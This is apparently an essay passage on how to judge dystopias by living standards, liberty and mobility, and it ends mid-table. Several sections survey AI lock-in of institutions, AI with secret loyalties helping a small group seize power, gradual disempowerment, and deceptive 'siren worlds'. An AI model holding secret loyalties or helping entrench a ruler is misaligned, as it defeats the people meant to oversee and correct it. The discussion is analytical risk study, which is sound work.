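3. Could the people who live there repair it?

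A critic who calls a society a dystopia has to say what minimum standard of life people there fall below, because a society is not a dystopia just for being ugly, dull or godless. The number of people below that minimum also matters, because every society has had some people below some minimum. In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child in a locked room. The city does that child a terrible wrong, but "dystopia" is an odd word for a place where everyone else lives well. No exact percentage marks the boundary, but a persecuted tenth of the population is surely enough, and even 1 per cent of humanity is about 80 million people.

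The possibility of repair separates a dystopia from a bad century. Suppose that a society has the same chance of repairing itself every year:

| Chance of repair each year | Average wait | Chance of lasting over 100 years | Chance of lasting over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 13% | About 1 in 600 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% |

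Franco's dictatorship in Spain lasted 36 years, but Spaniards dismantled it themselves soon after he died, so it belongs near the top row. Nobody can estimate the yearly chance precisely, and it can jump when a ruler dies, but anyone who calls a society a dystopia is claiming that the chance is very small.

Outsiders sometimes repair a broken society. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years, and it took a Vietnamese invasion to remove them. But people cannot count on a rescue, and if a regime ruled the whole world, there would be no outsiders to remove it.

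### Three imagined worlds

Oceania, the society in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), fails on all three criteria. Its government deliberately keeps people short of food and decent housing. The science fiction writer David Brin (2014) quotes the explanation in the novel's banned book that if everyone were comfortable, wealth "would confer no distinction" and the hierarchy would be in danger. If AI did the work and the policing, rulers might be able to let everyone live well and still keep control.

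Francis Fukuyama's *Our Posthuman Future* describes the telescreen, a two-way video screen, as the technology that let the government in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* abolish privacy. In the novel, most of the 85 per cent of people outside the Party don't have one at home. But the police kill the most gifted of them, who might lead a revolt, so the people most likely to rise socially are in the most danger.

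It is less clear whether anyone could repair Oceania. Winston Smith hopes that the masses will rebel, but his torturer tells him that the Party will rule for ever. The novelist Margaret Atwood points out that the book's appendix discusses the regime in the past tense and in ordinary English, which suggests that it eventually fell. Winston could not have known that, and an assessor can only use the evidence available at the time.

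The society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) easily passes on standard of living, because people have food, health, entertainment and a pleasant drug called soma. However, the state grows each person in a bottle for one of five castes, stunts the lower castes by giving their embryos less oxygen, and plays recordings to sleeping children to make them like their caste. Relative mobility is therefore zero, and hardly anybody wants to change caste.

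Liberty is harder to judge in the World State, because the police rarely need to stop anyone. An index based on arrests and censorship complaints might give it a respectable score. But before birth and throughout childhood, the state interferes with people's ability to want anything else. Berlin's warning about becoming free by learning to want less applies here. Reform is also unlikely, since the government sends the few clever dissidents to remote islands, where they live quite well among like-minded people but can no longer influence anyone else.

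The third of these worlds is much more like a present-day democracy. It is the country where the girl from the twentieth family lives, except that elections are fair and the law guarantees her dividend. Nobody there is below the floor for living standards or liberty, but nobody can change rank.

### When only mobility fails

Some people would call the girl's country a dystopia. They could argue that giving the lowest caste good houses doesn't make a caste system acceptable, and that people lack something basic if they can never change their position by their own efforts. They could add that families who stay on top for generations will probably find ways to weaken the elections too.

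Others would keep the word "dystopia" for worse places. Most people alive today would be better off in the girl's country, and many would move there if they could. No reform could let every family rise, because one family can move up in rank only if another moves down. Calling both her country and Oceania dystopias would also make the word less useful as a warning.

Asking whether the citizens can repair their country settles part of this disagreement. If they have political liberty, they can vote to tax inheritance heavily or to share out the family fortunes. If each generation considers this and declines, the country is static by choice, which may be disappointing but leaves the next generation free to decide differently. If most citizens want the change and the rich families can block it every time, the citizens lack political liberty as well as social mobility.

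In an intermediate case, an old constitution might protect the families' property with a clause that no majority can amend, while leaving everyone free to speak, travel, worship and vote on everything else. People who want a minimum level of mobility would have good reason to call that country a dystopia, but people who value mobility only as a means to other ends would set no minimum and would object mainly to the constitution.

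### Who wants the dystopia

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) treats an "unrecoverable dystopia" as one of three ways humanity could lose its potential, alongside extinction and a permanent collapse of civilization. His definition covers humanity's whole future, so a dictatorship in one country would not qualify. It also depends on how much value a world contains rather than on specific minimum standards, so people with different moral theories can disagree about which worlds count.

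Ord divides these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Each type needs a different kind of repair:

| Who wants it | Example | What repair would take |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A ruinous arms race that no country can safely leave | A way for everyone to stop at the same time |
| A few, who force it on the rest | *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | Removing the rulers, or outlasting them |
| Most people | *Brave New World*, roughly | New information, and the freedom to act on it |

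A society could survive even if nobody wanted it. Scott Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary country that has two rules. Everyone must give themselves painful electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but the first person to stop would die. A secret ballot might end it in a day, so a lot can depend on whether people have a safe way to find out what others want.

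### Why totalitarian rule might last

Totalitarian governments have so far been short-lived. In extracts from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", published on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether this was inherent or just luck. Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union and China relaxed after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were less fanatical.

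Caplan thinks a regime can last only if it solves the problem of succession. It needs future leaders who believe in the system, so it has an interest in keeping them away from foreign ideas. But a country that isolates its elite falls behind its rivals in technology and trade. As long as freer countries exist, the regime has to choose between falling behind them and risking that its future leaders will doubt the system. Caplan therefore most fears technologies that make succession easier and steps towards a world government, which would have no rivals to keep up with.

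In a passage from the chapter, which he quotes in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, he suggests, for example, that a regime could use genetic screening to protect itself from people inclined to doubt it. Genes predict a person's politics only weakly, so such tests would miss many future dissidents. Life extension would be simpler, since a dictator who didn't age would not need a successor.

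Orwell himself doubted that tyranny could last. In an essay on the political theorist James Burnham, quoted by Econlib, he predicted that the Russian regime would either become democratic or perish, because slavery "is no longer a stable basis for human society". His prediction depends on a claim about what modern economies need from people, and AI that replaces labour could make that claim false.

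The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists three forces that have ended totalitarian regimes: foreign competition, resistance at home and failed succession. According to its *Stable totalitarianism*, advanced AI could weaken all three by giving one state a decisive military lead, watching for signs of revolt, and pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator's death.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more (quoted in Econlib, 2008). 80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 per cent. Caplan's figure is about 0.5 per cent per century if spread evenly over the first thousand years, so the two estimates are closer than they look. Both are guesses, and they cover slightly different events, since 80,000 Hours also counts a regime that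 entrenches itself in one great power.

Even these figures may be too high. Most other countries would have a strong interest in stopping a state that tried to dominate them, and new technology can help rebels communicate as well as help governments spy. One reader of Caplan's post also argued that a world ruler would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for emergency powers.

### Institutions that AI could preserve

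Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make a more detailed argument in *AGI and Lock-In*, which 80,000 Hours calls the most extensive discussion it has seen of how AI could entrench a ruler. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They don't predict that this will happen, and the goals could also be good ones. The argument has four main steps:

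1. The founders record their goals in digital form, and computers keep many copies and correct any errors.
2. AI systems learn to interpret that record well enough to apply it to situations the founders never imagined.
3. AI systems loyal to the record replace the officials, soldiers and judges. They don't grow old, and if one starts to change its goals, the others can restore it from a stored copy.
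4. The institution becomes strong enough to survive rivals, rebellions and natural disasters.

Copying is the easiest step. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, and a computer resets all the copies to the majority value annually. With five copies, a file of a trillion bits would contain about ten errors after a million years. With seven, the chance of even one error would be about 1 in 29,000. This assumes that the copies fail independently, but one software fault or one saboteur could corrupt all seven.

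A perfect copy of a text also doesn't guarantee that its meaning stays the same. People today can read the exact words of old constitutions and still disagree about what they require. Finnveden and colleagues answer that AI systems could consult stored versions of the original interpreters, or detailed emulations of the founders' minds. This requires AI that reliably does what its designers intend, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. If the designers failed at this, the institution might still last, but it would preserve something nobody chose.

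Their last step is the most demanding, because the institution has to stay stronger than every rival, and a rigid institution may adapt more slowly than a flexible one. Only global dominance would remove the pressure from rivals. But a dystopia doesn't have to last a million years. One that lasted 300 years would be bad enough for the people living in it, and would require much less perfect technology.

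A small group would first have to gain control. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) summarizes work by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on three ways AI could help it do so. AI systems could be loyal to a leader instead of an institution, they could have secret loyalties, or a few people could have sole access to AI that is good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. The essay recommends, among other things, that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that AI systems refuse to help with coups.

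### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anybody seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work and cooperation, so they run into trouble if they treat people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than voting, and that people underestimate it because they have never seen a society without it.

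Like Laine, Kulveit and colleagues expect states to need their citizens less once AI does the work and the fighting. They add that AI could replace many of the officials and judges who apply the laws. No one would need to plan this, because companies and governments that handed control to AI would outcompete those that kept people in charge. The usual checks might not help either, because companies that grow rich from AI can lobby the governments that regulate them.

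In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever. Elections continue, crime falls and public services improve, but officials rely on AI systems that voters cannot understand, and a growing share of the economy serves purposes that have little to do with people. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities.

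Relative disempowerment is hard to classify because people may stay above the minimum standards for living conditions and freedom from interference while losing the ability to change anything. If conditions later became intolerable, it would be too late to act. This is a good reason to ask, while life is still good, whether a society could repair itself.

Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is less convinced of the danger unless AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its designers did not intend. He argues that even if people earned no wages, income would go to the human owners of capital, and aligned AI could invest it for them. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control, because truthful AI advisers would warn them and a group that small could reach an agreement. He guesses that everybody losing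 power despite technically aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Davidson also thinks that people could respond as the problem develops, with help from AI, and that letting aligned AI make decisions might be an improvement, because human leaders are often selfish and incompetent. But he accepts that most people could lose influence while a small elite keeps it. That outcome would be almost as dystopian as one in which everybody lost influence.

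Defenders of the original argument reply that people can keep formal power while losing real control. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, although he has little say over how the government spends them. Critics answer that English kings lost most of their power through civil war, an execution and a revolution, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of control.

Another dispute is whether better advice leads to better cooperation. In a comment in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one author imagines several local governments in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat that serves it faithfully. The diplomats might negotiate peace, or they might race to make binding threats. The author isn't sure whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent together.

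Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection to the slow scenario, which is that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out conflict and organised resistance. People respond to what they believe is coming, as they do in a bank run, so the expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI exists. In his account, the resistance would face powerful opponents, because a handful of corporations control leading AI research with support from banks, investors and government agencies.

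His criticism is most persuasive for the period when people still have leverage. Past movements could win partly because workers could strike and soldiers could refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues expect this leverage to disappear, so the outcome may depend on whether people organise before it does.

### Looking good and looking strange

A society can also pass every test because somebody chose it for passing them. In 2014, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described *siren worlds*, possible futures designed to look wonderful on every point people check and to be terrible in ways they don't. He also described *marketing worlds*, which nobody designed to deceive. They get chosen because a search through a huge number of possible futures picks out whichever ones appeal most to the people choosing.

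Suppose an AI system simulates a million futures and scores each one out of 100 on the three criteria. A hundred thousand are good and score between 80 and 95. Ten are fakes that only look good and score 100, and the rest score below 80. A planner who picks the highest score is certain to get a fake, but one who picks at random from those scoring 80 or above has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting one. Armstrong suggested limiting the search in roughly this way, by accepting a future that is good enough instead of seeking the one that looks best. This fails if someone dishonest chooses which futures the planner sees, because most of the high-scoring ones could then be fakes.

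People can easily tell that Oceania is less free than New Zealand, but Orwell wanted his readers to see what was wrong with Oceania, and nobody designed New Zealand to fool inspectors. A capable AI that learned to make this comparison might still be fooled by a siren world. Inspectors have a better chance of detecting one if they choose some of their questions after the designers have finished, and if they can speak privately to people they pick themselves.

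The opposite mistake is to condemn a good society because it is strange. A visitor from 1800 might be horrified by a modern city where strangers look after small children all day, many old people live apart from their families and few people pray. But the visitor would have trouble naming a floor that these people had fallen below. Disgust can be a reason to look more closely at a society, but it doesn't show that the society has fallen below a floor.

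A strange society can be bad even if its members are content, as the castes are in Huxley's *Brave New World*. What people choose when they have a real alternative is better evidence. Amish communities in North America restrict technology and end formal schooling at about 14, which many outsiders find oppressive. Young people decide whether to join the church, and most do. This is evidence in the community's favour, but it is weaker than it seems, because their short schooling makes it harder to earn a living elsewhere and they may lose close family ties if they leave.

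### Early warning signs

Some changes would make a dystopia more likely well before many people fell below a floor:

| Criterion | Warning sign | Why it matters early |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of living | Land, energy and food become expensive for people without capital, while output grows | AI-run businesses may be starting to outbid households |
| Standard of living | The government gets very little revenue from ordinary people's work and spending | It can neglect them without losing money |
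| Individual liberty | People who want to leave lose their savings or payments, or no country accepts them | They can no longer escape mistreatment |
| Individual liberty | People who lose an election or a court case cannot try again | Mistakes become permanent |
| Individual liberty | The police and army need few human staff | Nobody is in a position to refuse an order |
| Social mobility | People at the top hardly ever lose their place against their will | They may be able to block any challenge |
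| Social mobility | Ordinary votes can no longer change the rules on inheritance and ownership | The present order may outlast the people who agreed to it |

A single sign can be a false alarm. Norway gets much of its revenue from oil and is still a democracy, and house prices can rise because a town council blocks construction. Several signs together are stronger evidence, especially if they have worsened for years.

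Freedom to leave has usually protected the people who stay as well. By 1961 about 3.5 million people had left East Germany, and the government built the Berlin Wall largely because it needed to keep its workers. A government that relied on AI instead of workers might be happy to see its critics go. People could still escape across an open border, but their leaving would put little pressure on the rulers.

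When a law expires, people who lost the original vote can get another chance to oppose it. Forethought suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every law naturally expires after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, started with interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones five years later. Expiry dates work only if refusing renewal is a real option, so a parliament that renews everything without debate is a bad sign.

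Researchers could test whether rulers still depend on the people they govern by estimating how many would have to stop cooperating before the government could no longer function. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Armed police and soldiers were ready to stop them, but local commanders held back, and the regime collapsed within weeks. If machines had been guarding the streets, whoever controlled them might have decided whether to stop the march.

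## What a future that meets all three criteria could still lack

Suppose voters reform the country where the girl from the twentieth family lives. They break up the great fortunes and give every citizen a legal right to the public dividend. Anyone with a promising idea can get public money to try it, so children often end up at a very different rank from their parents. The country would score well on standard of living, liberty and social mobility, but it would still have almost no paid work, and many people suspect that life there would be empty. In a recent American poll, 67 per cent said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

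### People who already live without paid work

Many people already live without paid work. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) compares existing studies of unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners, citizens of the Gulf states and financially dependent spouses. Its four authors work at Google DeepMind but write in their own names. They gave most weight to studies that follow people for years, or that use events such as plant closures, where workers lose their jobs through no fault of their own. They chose the studies by judgement, so another team might have chosen differently.

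Losing a job can do lasting harm. In Denmark, workers who lost their jobs in plant closures had a 79 per cent higher risk of dying that year, and still had an 11 per cent higher risk 20 years later. The risk is low at working age, so if 3 people in 1,000 would normally die in a year, 79 per cent more means about 5. Unemployed people are also less satisfied with their lives than lost income alone would explain, and the damage grows the longer they are out of work. Yet some studies find that their day-to-day mood is about the same as that of people with jobs, because they have more leisure and many people do not enjoy working.

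The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, social contact, status, regular activity and a purpose shared with others. Her critic David Fryer thought that unemployment hurts mainly because people without money cannot plan their lives. An Australian study of unemployed people tested both ideas. Financial strain was the best predictor of how people felt. Status, structure and shared purpose also predicted it, but social contact and regular activity did not. If that holds more widely, a public dividend would solve the largest problem of unemployment, financial strain, but would not replace the status, structure and shared purpose that a job provides.

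Retirees do much better. More than 90 per cent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through retirement, about 70 per cent changed little, 25 per cent got worse and then recovered, and 5 per cent improved. The study found no group that stayed worse off, but it included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, so it may have missed some who fared badly. Studies that compare countries with different retirement rules also find that stopping work early weakens people's memory and other mental abilities, an effect that satisfaction surveys do not measure.

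### Choosing to stop

Chan and colleagues think choice explains much of the difference between retirees and unemployed people. Between 20 and 30 per cent of workers say they had to retire, for example because they fell ill, lost their job or needed to care for someone. In several countries, people who chose to retire have better physical and mental health than those who had to, even after researchers adjust for earlier health, income, type of job and other life events. Similarly, in a study of mothers, those at home who wanted a job coped worst, worse even than those who worked because they needed the money but would rather have been at home.

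The review concludes that agency matters beyond material circumstances, but it gives no figure for the gap between chosen and forced retirement, so it cannot show whether choice matters more than money. Researchers also cannot assign people to retire willingly or unwillingly. Someone whose retirement goes badly may later remember it as forced, and declining health may make a worker more likely both to leave unwillingly and to become unhappy.

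Choice also doesn't explain all of the review's findings. In a German study, unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and officially retired, though their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found 23 per cent less depression once people passed their country's early retirement age. These people gained little control over their lives, but nobody expected them to look for work any more. Unemployment also hurts people less when their partner or many people in their region are out of work too.

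Lottery winners have more choice than most people, yet in American and Swedish studies between 85 and 89 per cent of them kept working. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000, which would not support most people for life. But in an American study with an average prize of $7.2 million, the winners who kept working had won an average of $5.2 million. Many of the Swedish winners used the money to take a few weeks off or shorten their hours.

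### From jobless people to a jobless society

None of these groups lives as people would in a society where AI does nearly all the work:

| Group | Main finding | What would be different |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | Less satisfied, and more likely to die early | They have lost income, and most of their neighbours work |
| Retirees | Mostly satisfied | They have a career behind them, and most chose to stop |
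| Lottery winners | Most keep working | They still have jobs to keep |
| Gulf state citizens in public jobs | Happier than private-sector workers | Governments paid them well for light work |

Life in a society without paid work might be easier than unemployment is today, since everyone would have an income and nobody would look down on a neighbour for having no job. It might be harder than retirement, because people could not choose to work and the young would have no career to look back on. The studies provide little evidence about people who grow up expecting never to be needed.

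Studies of unemployed people are a better guide to the transition, because the first people to lose their jobs to AI would still live among people who work. They would probably suffer much as unemployed people do now. Having more unemployed people around them might not protect their health, as the Danish study found that job loss raised the risk of death more where local unemployment was high. Public support seems to help. After plant closures, depression rose almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets, though attitudes to work also differ.

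Some activities can replace part of what a job provides. Older people benefit from volunteering for as little as one hour a week, though going beyond two hours adds little. Governments can also create jobs. The Civilian Conservation Corps employed young American men on conservation work during the Great Depression, and participants lived about a year longer and earned 4.6 per cent more over their lives.

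Government jobs can leave people dependent. After oil prices crashed in the 2010s, Gulf governments cut subsidies on necessities and often repressed citizens who objected. Depending on a spouse carries a similar risk. American women who divorce after 50 see their standard of living fall by 45 per cent on average, compared with 21 per cent for men, partly because many women gave up paid work to raise children.

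Individual liberty already covers choice and dependence, so the evidence on them does not justify a fourth criterion. It does support counting effective freedom as well as negative liberty, because a woman who wants a job and cannot find one at any wage is not free to work in practice, even though nobody interferes with her.

### Income, satisfaction and meaning

The economist Betsey Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, asks whether the income from AI would make people happier and how they would find meaning without work. She is fairly hopeful about happiness, provided that everyone shares in the gains. Life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, both within and between countries, so each doubling of income raises it by about the same amount. She finds no income at which it stops rising.

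This pattern cannot continue forever on a scale that ends at 10. If each doubling of income added half a point, an American at the national average of 7.7 would reach 10 once her income had grown about 24-fold. The next fourfold increase, to roughly a hundred times her starting income, could not raise her score. Stevenson cautions that the data do not rule out a limit above the incomes people have reached so far.

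Income is a much poorer guide to meaning. When Gallup asked people in 132 countries whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning, people in poor countries were more likely to say yes. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this pattern disappeared when they accounted for how religious each country was, so wealth may not reduce meaning by itself. A country's average income also has little connection with whether its people felt bored the day before, or proud of something they did.

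Since 2024, the Japanese government has asked people to rate their *ikigai*, roughly what makes life worth living, from 0 to 10. People with higher incomes report slightly more of it, but it is much more strongly associated with volunteering and taking part in community life. The survey can't show whether volunteering gives people a purpose or having a purpose leads them to volunteer.

Paid work is more meaningful for some people than for others. Low-income workers often feel more purpose after they retire, probably because their jobs offered little of it. Stevenson points out that when most women were shut out of paid work, many found meaning in their families and communities. So people can find meaning without wages, though many of those women would have liked the choice to work for pay.

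Judging a future only by its final state leaves out the people who lived through the transition. During the Industrial Revolution, between about 1760 and 1840, British output per person grew while real wages hardly rose, so a typical worker born as the new machines spread had stopped working before people like him benefited from them. If AI followed a similar path, a country could meet all three criteria in 2100 after failing two generations on the way.

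### Purpose when nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the end of paid work *shallow redundancy*, because people could still do useful things such as exercising, cooking or raising children. He describes a harder problem, *deep redundancy*, in which technology would do those things better too. If a pill kept people fit and a machine looked after children more skilfully than any parent, people would lose their current reasons for much of what they do.

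Bostrom thinks life could still have a point. People could enjoy beauty and pleasure, and they could set themselves artificial purposes, as climbers do when they walk up a mountain they could reach by helicopter. People can also give each other purposes that no machine could fulfil. For example, a grandmother may want her grandson to learn her favourite song and sing it to her himself, and a perfect recording would not satisfy her.

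Professional mathematicians may already have experienced some deep redundancy. Fakti.bg's *Artificial Intelligence Could Make Us Richer*, a summary of a *New York Times* column by Ezra Klein, describes their reaction when OpenAI published more than 700 manuscripts that solved nearly 400 difficult problems. "Mathematicians did not want this work done", said the Association for Human Mathematics, which has about 1,000 members. Its members are as rich and free as before and can still work on the problems for pleasure, but they lost the chance to solve them first and to contribute something others needed. People who benefit from the results may well find that loss acceptable.

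A future that meets all three criteria could still leave people without meaning in their lives. A high standard of living gives people time to look for a purpose and liberty lets them pursue it, but neither guarantees that they will find one. A liberal can reply that governments owe people only the opportunity to look. On that view, a free country whose citizens are bored may be disappointing, but its institutions have done nothing wrong.

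Measuring meaning without favouring one idea of the good life is possible but awkward. Surveys can let people judge for themselves, so a monk and a chess player may both rate their lives 9 out of 10. But a government could raise the average with propaganda or drugs, as in Huxley's *Brave New World*. Researchers could ask instead whether people have a long-term project and whether somebody relies on them. The answers are harder to manipulate, but the questions favour active lives over contemplative ones. Publishing the results beside the main scores, without setting a target for them, would avoid the worst of both problems.

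### Relationships

A person can be rich, free and upwardly mobile and still have nobody to talk to, so relationships are an obvious candidate for a fourth criterion. Richard Ngo's essay *Characterising utopia* (2020) gives them an important place in a good future. In the United States, average time spent with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 minutes in 2020, according to Stevenson, and most of the fall came before the pandemic. One American in three now reports being lonely, and a quarter lack social or emotional support.

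Losing paid work need not leave people more isolated. European studies find that unemployed people do not necessarily see less of their friends and family, and sometimes see more of them. Those who drop out of clubs and outings often do so because they can't afford them. A generous dividend and more free time could therefore help people keep up their friendships.

AI could make people need one another less. People often become close by helping each other, for instance when a neighbour looks after the children or a friend helps with a move. If machines did all of this, people would have to seek each other's company for its own sake, and some would find an AI companion easier to be with.

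The three criteria cover the conditions for relationships but not relationships themselves. Free time and places to meet belong to the standard of living, and freedom of association belongs to liberty. No policy can guarantee friendship, because people must be free to decline it. This is a reason to be careful about setting a minimum standard for relationships, although Nussbaum's list of capabilities and the flourishing metrics both include belonging.

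Loneliness is easier to measure than meaning. A survey can ask whether people have somebody to turn to in a crisis and whether they have as much company as they want, which avoids counting a contented hermit as lonely. Researchers should ask separately about human friends and AI companions, since people may disagree about whether an AI companion is a friend, and a single question would hide any shift from one to the other.

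### A share in collective decisions

In his column of 18 October 2026, Klein asked readers whether they would press a button that made them richer than ever, with new cures, cheap energy and no drudgery. In return, AI would advance so far that they could barely understand their world, and they could never take back control. He was inclined to say no. Fondacaro (2026) recounts in *Would I Press the AI Button?* that Klein draws on Fukuyama to argue that people want recognition and struggle as well as prosperity, and concludes that AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity".

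Fondacaro thinks Klein describes how AI looks to people at the top of the intellectual hierarchy. Klein's father is a mathematician, so AI that outthinks the best human minds is a real loss to him. Most people have never been at the frontier of knowledge and already rely on experts whose work they don't understand. Fondacaro argues that for them, the institutions and markets that AI enters matter more than how clever it is. This argument answers the complaint about inferiority better than the one about control, because people have some control even over experts they don't understand. A patient can choose another surgeon, or vote for a government that regulates surgeons.

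Whether liberty includes a say in collective decisions depends on how liberty is defined. Berlin's negative liberty does not require a say, but Rawls's basic liberties and Pettit's non-domination do. The definition used here is close to Pettit's on this point, so it already includes most of what Klein wants to keep. But it does not require citizens to understand what they are deciding, so they might keep every political right and still vote on questions that only machines could follow.

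Researchers can measure citizens' political influence by comparing what governments do with what citizens say they prefer, without deciding what people should want. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page did this for 1,779 American policy questions. After accounting for the views of affluent people and interest groups, they found that the average citizen's views made almost no difference. Critics replied that affluent and average citizens agree on most questions, so average citizens often get what they want anyway. The same test would work in an economy run by AI, as long as researchers also checked that AI had not shaped citizens' preferences.

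### Piper and Hanania on what people can look forward to

In her essay "What happens if we build it and nobody dies?", the journalist Kelsey Piper considers the case where AI goes well. In a passage quoted in *Humans Were Never in Control* (Hanania, 2026), she describes the world futurists expect, in which GDP rises a hundredfold or even a thousandfold. She sees "not all that much that most of us can look forward to" in it. She thinks AI that powerful should let people build a world they would be eager to live in, rather than one they accept unhappily.

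The essay annoyed the political commentator Richard Hanania, who replied on 21 November that people never controlled their future and should stop demanding the impossible. A good deal of history supports him. No electorate chose the Industrial Revolution, most people who ever lived had no vote, and even in a modern democracy a single vote almost never decides an election.

But people can have a great deal of control as a group even when each has little individually. Voters regularly remove governments, and strikes have won shorter hours and higher pay. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, this works partly because governments and employers need people, and AI could end that need. The future could then differ from the past in the way that matters most to Piper's side of the argument. People may also be able to get something they have never had, just as they eradicated a human disease for the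 first time in the twentieth century.

Hanania's reply also does not fully answer Piper's complaint that a future ordinary people would want is missing. People can look forward to things they do not control, as a child looks forward to summer. Whether they want a future depends on what it contains as well as on who chose it.

Her doubt is easier to share in a rich country. Parents in a poor country who have lost a child to malaria have a great deal to hope for from a hundredfold rise in income, including medicine, electricity and a safe house. The doubt is stronger for people born after the rise, who would be used to the wealth and might expect little further change. Absolute mobility partly addresses it, since people who expect to live better than their parents have something to look forward to. But it misses hopes unrelated to income, such as raising a family or finishing a book. Surveys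 can cover those too if they ask people to rate their lives now and as they expect them to be in five years, and then ask what they are looking forward to.

### Animals and AI systems

The three criteria concern people, so a country could meet them all while treating other beings terribly. Farmers and fishers kill animals on an enormous scale, including more than 80 billion land animals a year, mostly chickens. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024), signed by scientists and philosophers, states that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates. If AI made meat cheaper by running larger and more crowded farms, the human standard of living would rise and far more animals might suffer. AI could also help scientists grow meat without animals, so that raising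 the standard of living this way would no longer conflict with protecting animals.

Animal welfare raises the question of whose lives the three criteria cover, rather than adding a fourth. A hen needs food, health and space, so she can have a better or worse standard of living, and she can be more or less free to move. Social mobility has no obvious counterpart for her. Some philosophers would apply the criteria only to humans, because they think morality rests on agreements between people who can make and keep them. A common objection is that babies can't make agreements either, yet nearly everyone thinks their suffering matters.

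Researchers can measure much of an animal's welfare without deciding what a good life for it would be. They record injuries and disease, and test how hard the animal will work to get something. Hens about to lay, for example, will push through heavily weighted doors to reach a nest. Comparing a hen's welfare with a person's is much harder, because no experiment can determine how much weight the hen's should get. If a country has 50 million people and 500 million chickens, and a chicken's welfare counts for 1 per cent of a person's, the chickens together count for as much as 5 million people. At 0.01 per cent, they count for as much as 50,000.

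It is an open question whether AI systems have any welfare at all. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future, and that companies should start preparing for it. Sceptics think consciousness depends on a living body, or that systems trained on human writing only imitate the way people talk about their feelings. If the systems suffered, a society that lived on their work would depend on forced labour for its high standard of living.

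Extending the criteria to AI would also raise problems that do not arise with animals. If a system could be copied a million times overnight, giving each copy a vote would let whoever paid for the computers decide elections. A system's owner could also train it to say that it was happy, or that it felt nothing, so researchers could learn little just by asking it. They can examine how it processes information for features that are important in theories of consciousness, but those features differ from theory to theory.

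## Why avoiding dystopia does not bring about utopia

A Catholic, a Marxist and a libertarian would probably agree that no government should starve or torture its people, because hunger and torture get in the way of almost any life a person might want. But they would describe three different best possible societies, because they disagree about which lives are most worth living, and each might hate living in the other two.

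People also disagree about what is terrible, though less than they do about what is ideal. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, lists what people with different moral outlooks would call a catastrophe in today's world. Opponents of abortion would point to more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to children dying of preventable diseases, and many religious believers to the spread of atheism. Still, a minimum standard for food or medical care has much wider support than any plan for an ideal society.

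A country can meet the minimum standard on every measure and still be far from the best it could be. Suppose assessors score countries on standard of living, liberty and social mobility, in steps of 0.1 up to a maximum of 1, and avoiding dystopia requires at least 0.5 on each. Of the 216 combinations of scores that meet all three minimums, only 8 have every score at 0.9 or above. The combinations are not equally likely, so these counts don't give the odds of reaching utopia, but they illustrate how many different futures count as "not a dystopia".

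### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill expresses the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers, *Surviving* and *Flourishing*. *Surviving* is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, for example through extinction. *Flourishing* is how good the future will be on average if humanity avoids that loss, as a percentage of the best feasible future.

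To illustrate, he uses an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future 10 per cent as good as it could be, which he says is close to his own view:

| What people achieve | Chance of surviving | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
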